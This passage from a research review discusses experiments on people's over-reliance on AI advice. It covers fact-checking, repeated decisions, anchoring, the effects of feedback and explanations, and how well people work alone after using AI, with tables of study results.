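| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

People used wrong predictions about half as often as right ones, so they distinguished the two much better than Kim and colleagues' participants did. The experiment can't show whether the evidence helped, because every group had access to it. The claims were also different, and participants could reject a prediction without committing to the opposite answer.

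Explanations made people less likely to open all the documents but did not significantly increase over-reliance. This is weak evidence that explanations are harmless. The explanation of the verdict raised the use of wrong predictions by 4 points, almost as much as explanations without links did in Kim and colleagues' experiment (4.6 points). With about 70 people in each group and four wrong predictions per person, the study could easily have missed an effect of that size.

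The design also encouraged people to judge the AI. In early trial sessions, Warren and colleagues asked whether each claim was true, and found that people often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers therefore asked instead whether people would use the AI's prediction, and limited them to five minutes per claim. If evidence is short enough to read in full, people may have little need for the verdict, and the fact-checker may be most useful for finding the documents.

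The "do more research" option resembles "I don't know", although it also covered cases where people thought the AI was wrong. Fact-checkers chose it for 64% of the AI's wrong predictions and 27% of its right ones. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people with AI advice declined to answer at most 8% of the time. They had only the AI's answer and their own memory of the film. The fact-checkers had documents that could contradict the AI, and a button that made further checking a normal response.

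## Long series of decisions: how reliance changes with continued use

People in the chatbot and fact-checking experiments made six to eight decisions each. Someone who works with an AI every day may make that many in an hour. Over months, they could become more careful because they have seen the AI fail, or less careful because it has usually been right. Most experiments last a single session, so researchers mostly have to compare the start of the session with the end.

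### Fifty biographies in a row

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, suspected that the design of experiments causes some of the over-reliance researchers measure. Experiments often give people 20 to 50 similar cases in a row (the meal experiment had 26), and people who get bored partway through may stop checking the AI's advice. Many people who use AI at work don't make decisions in such long runs, so the experiments might overstate how much they over-rely on it.

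As in the experiment on ambiguous biographies, the 47 participants read biographies and judged each person's profession with an AI's suggestions, and some also saw highlighted words. Each participant read 50 biographies, and the AI was wrong on one in every block of five. The order was random, so later biographies were no harder on average than earlier ones. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while the others received five at a time through WhatsApp, at least an hour apart.

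The straight lines that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the results imply roughly these changes:

| | Over-reliance, first block | Over-reliance, last block | Seconds, first biography | Seconds, last biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session, no explanation | 47% | 60% | 24 | 10 |
| One session, highlights | 47% | 60% | 26 | 13 |
| Ten sessions, no explanation | 56% | 51% | 51 | 26 |
| Ten sessions, highlights | 58% | 71% | 53 | 28 |

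In three of the four groups, over-reliance rose by about 13 percentage points while people spent less and less time on each biography. It fell slightly in the fourth, but Zhang and colleagues warn that this may be noise, because each group had only about 12 people.

If this was complacency, it may still have improved people's decisions overall. In the single session without explanations, the fitted lines imply that acceptance of right suggestions also rose, from about 78% to 88%. Because the AI was right four times out of five, people probably made at least five more correct decisions in every hundred by the end than at the start.

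Long runs of cases also can't explain most of the over-reliance, because people accepted about half of the wrong suggestions in the first block, before they had much chance to get tired or to learn how good the AI was. Some would no doubt have made the same mistakes without the AI.

People who worked in short sessions accepted no fewer errors than the single-session group, although Zhang and colleagues had expected the short sessions to keep them fresh. They took about twice as long over each biography, perhaps because they were reading on their phones. In the analysis by block, they over-relied significantly more than the single-session group. When each person's answers are averaged over the whole series, that difference can't be distinguished from ordinary variation between people (*p* = 0.21). The rise in over-reliance during the series is more trustworthy, because it compares the same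 people early and late.

The paper concludes that common study designs may encourage over-reliance, but that people may also come to trust any AI that is usually right, which would happen at work too. The short sessions should have helped to separate these explanations. However, participants found so many sessions annoying, so ten short ones may have been as tiresome as one long one.

### First impressions of an AI

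The order of people's experiences with an AI might also matter. If an AI happens to do well at first, people may form a high opinion of it and revise that opinion too little when it later fails. This would be anchoring on the system as a whole, and a few more seconds for each decision might not weaken it.

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, tested this with 110 students who had to check whether kitchen staff were following a set of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students could search 30 cooking videos with an AI tool that sorted them by whether they showed a given activity. The tool was good at recognising some things, such as carrots, and bad at others, such as pineapples. Half the students began with four rules that brought out its strengths and ended with four that brought out its weaknesses.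 The other half had the reverse order.

Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first made significantly fewer mistakes about the rules. But they underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at, and were less sure of their estimates. They had seen its strengths most recently, so this looks like a lasting first impression.

The evidence about over-reliance is less direct, because Nourani and colleagues counted mistakes over all the rules, not how often students accepted a wrong search result. Tiredness could also have produced the difference. Students who began with the system's weaknesses were still fresh when they handled the rules that exposed them. The others reached those rules at the end, when they may have been checking less, like the people reading biographies. The effect was also modest, since the order explained about 6% of the variation in mistakes.

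Explanations did not reduce the effect of the order. Students who could see which segments of a video the tool had relied on, and what it had detected there, made about as many mistakes as the others. They predicted the tool's output correctly 60% of the time, the same as students without explanations, but were significantly more confident in these predictions.

Two larger experiments found weaker effects. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) showed 713 people blurred photographs in which a fictitious AI had drawn a box to mark a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, everyone saw 40 images, and the AI was right on 60% of them overall. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for some people, fell from 80% to 40% for others and stayed constant for the rest.

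People who saw most of the errors early were slightly less influenced by wrong boxes on difficult images. Their final boxes overlapped with the AI's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups. The groups hardly differed on easy images, and all three rated the AI nearly the same for accuracy and trustworthiness.

In the second experiment, people worked with a poor, middling or good AI for 40 images. After a five-second wait in which the screen announced an update, everyone saw the same 40 new images with an AI that was right 60% of the time. The three groups agreed with it almost equally often (61% to 63%). Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people start afresh when they hear that an AI has changed. If so, an AI's bad reputation may not last after an update, but people would also forget useful lessons about where the AI fails.

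People can also stay anchored on their own answers through repeated use. In *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2022) had people rate the credit of ten companies per session, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were. People were more likely to adjust their estimates when the AI's advice differed greatly from them, but their first estimates remained strong anchors. They depended on those estimates less when they could see the company's score from the previous year.

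### Finding out who was right

People can learn where an AI fails through long use only if they find out when it fails. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites research by Lu and Yin in which people with little feedback used rules of thumb that led to both over-reliance and under-reliance.

The broadest evidence on feedback comes from a re-analysis of *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). That paper pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, in standard deviations), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Showing an explanation made no significant difference.

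In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Both results fit the general pattern, in which combining the two helped when people were better than the AI and did harm when the AI was better. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

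On yes-or-no questions, a person working with an AI does worse than the AI alone only if they reject more right advice than wrong advice. The average loss in accuracy compared with the AI alone is therefore partly a sign of under-reliance, and not necessarily of over-reliance. A remedy that removes this loss may work by making people follow the AI more.

Newer studies of generative AI show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and pool 1,955 results from these studies. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, from the 171 results that allowed the comparison). This time, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone, though the studies may have differed in other ways.

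Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. Two of them independently coded all 74 papers behind that result for features such as practice trials, the number of cases and whether participants received feedback during the main task, usually the right answer after each case. They kept the original coding for explanations. The typical study had one session, 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback.

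The table shows their estimates of how people with AI compared with either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. A positive number means the combination did better.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Results with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

With explanations but no feedback, the human-AI combination clearly did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, it tended to do better, although the interval includes zero. The two estimates differ by 0.60 (95% credible interval 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, there was no good evidence that feedback mattered.

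People may need both highlights and feedback to learn when to doubt the AI. Suppose an AI that reads biographies gives too much weight to the word "professor". Highlights show that it relied on the word, and feedback shows that it was wrong. After a few such cases, a person could learn to be suspicious whenever that word is highlighted. Feedback alone would mainly show how often the AI is right, while highlights alone would make each wrong answer look reasonable. This could work only for errors with a pattern, which Schemmer and colleagues call systematic.

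But the evidence is thin. Berger and colleagues' estimate for feedback with explanations rests on 24 results, and their list of feedback studies names only four papers that combined the two. None of the 74 papers compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so the studies with feedback may have had easier tasks or more suitable AIs. Berger and colleagues checked the other characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, and the direction of the result didn't change, but they still describe it as a correlation that needs to be tested in experiments. The fall in over-reliance among chatbot users who got both feedback and payment is consistent with their result.

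The re-analysis also provides little evidence about over-reliance itself, because it measures overall performance. In three studies with data on individual decisions, Berger and colleagues found that when people had informative signals, they learned to side with an AI that was better than they were. Learning to trust the AI more in this way would reduce under-reliance but could increase over-reliance.

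Feedback is also harder to get outside a laboratory. Berger and colleagues note that people learn well from prompt, accurate feedback but badly when it is late or noisy. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. Even good feedback may not be enough. De Jong describes a study in which Riedl and Bogert followed chess players over time. Some players who used AI feedback improved and others stagnated, depending on how they engaged with it.

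### Working without the AI afterwards

Continued use may also change what people are able or willing to do on their own. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three experiments that lasted about 13 to 15 minutes each. Some participants solved a series of problems with GPT-5 available, and others solved the same problems without it. The first group then lost access to the AI without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. They could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor wrong answers affected their pay.

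| | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, no AI before | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are significant except the second experiment's difference in skipping. Unlike the four-week study of news headlines, these experiments had a comparison group without AI, so boredom or harder problems at the end can't explain the results.

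The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants who were bad at fractions could reach three by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions removed 41 of 163 people from the group without AI and only six of 191 from the group with it. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, which fixed this flaw, and the difference between the groups in problems solved shrank from 16 points to 6.

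Liu and colleagues emphasise that people gave up more easily, but skipping can account for only about half of the drop in each experiment, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest came from wrong answers, and lack of practice may explain many of them. The comparison group had just worked through a series of similar problems and seen the solution after each mistake, while many people with the AI had asked it for answers. Those people may have missed a chance to improve rather than lost an ability.

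How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked it for answers, and when they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the comparison group, which had not used AI. But people chose how to use the AI, and the 12% who ignored it solved 89%, well above the comparison group, although neither group had used any AI. The people who ignored it were probably more capable or more determined to begin with, so some of the gap between the other users may also reflect differences that existed before they used the AI.

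The results are consistent with a habit that forms quickly. Liu and colleagues suggest that after a run of instant answers, ordinary effort starts to feel greater, and that people who don't work alone never find out what they can do unaided. The three final problems came immediately after the AI was removed, so we don't know how long the effect lasts or whether it builds up over months. Some people may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing a useful tool, and they had little reason not to, since nothing was at stake.

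These experiments can't measure over-reliance, because Liu and colleagues gave the AI the correct solutions in advance, so following it was the right choice. The habit could still lead to over-reliance later. If unaided work feels harder, so will checking an answer, and on the cost-benefit account people will check less. People who have practised less will also recognise fewer errors. Researchers could test this by leaving the AI in place after the first ten minutes, letting it make some mistakes, and comparing how many its regular users catch with how many newcomers do.
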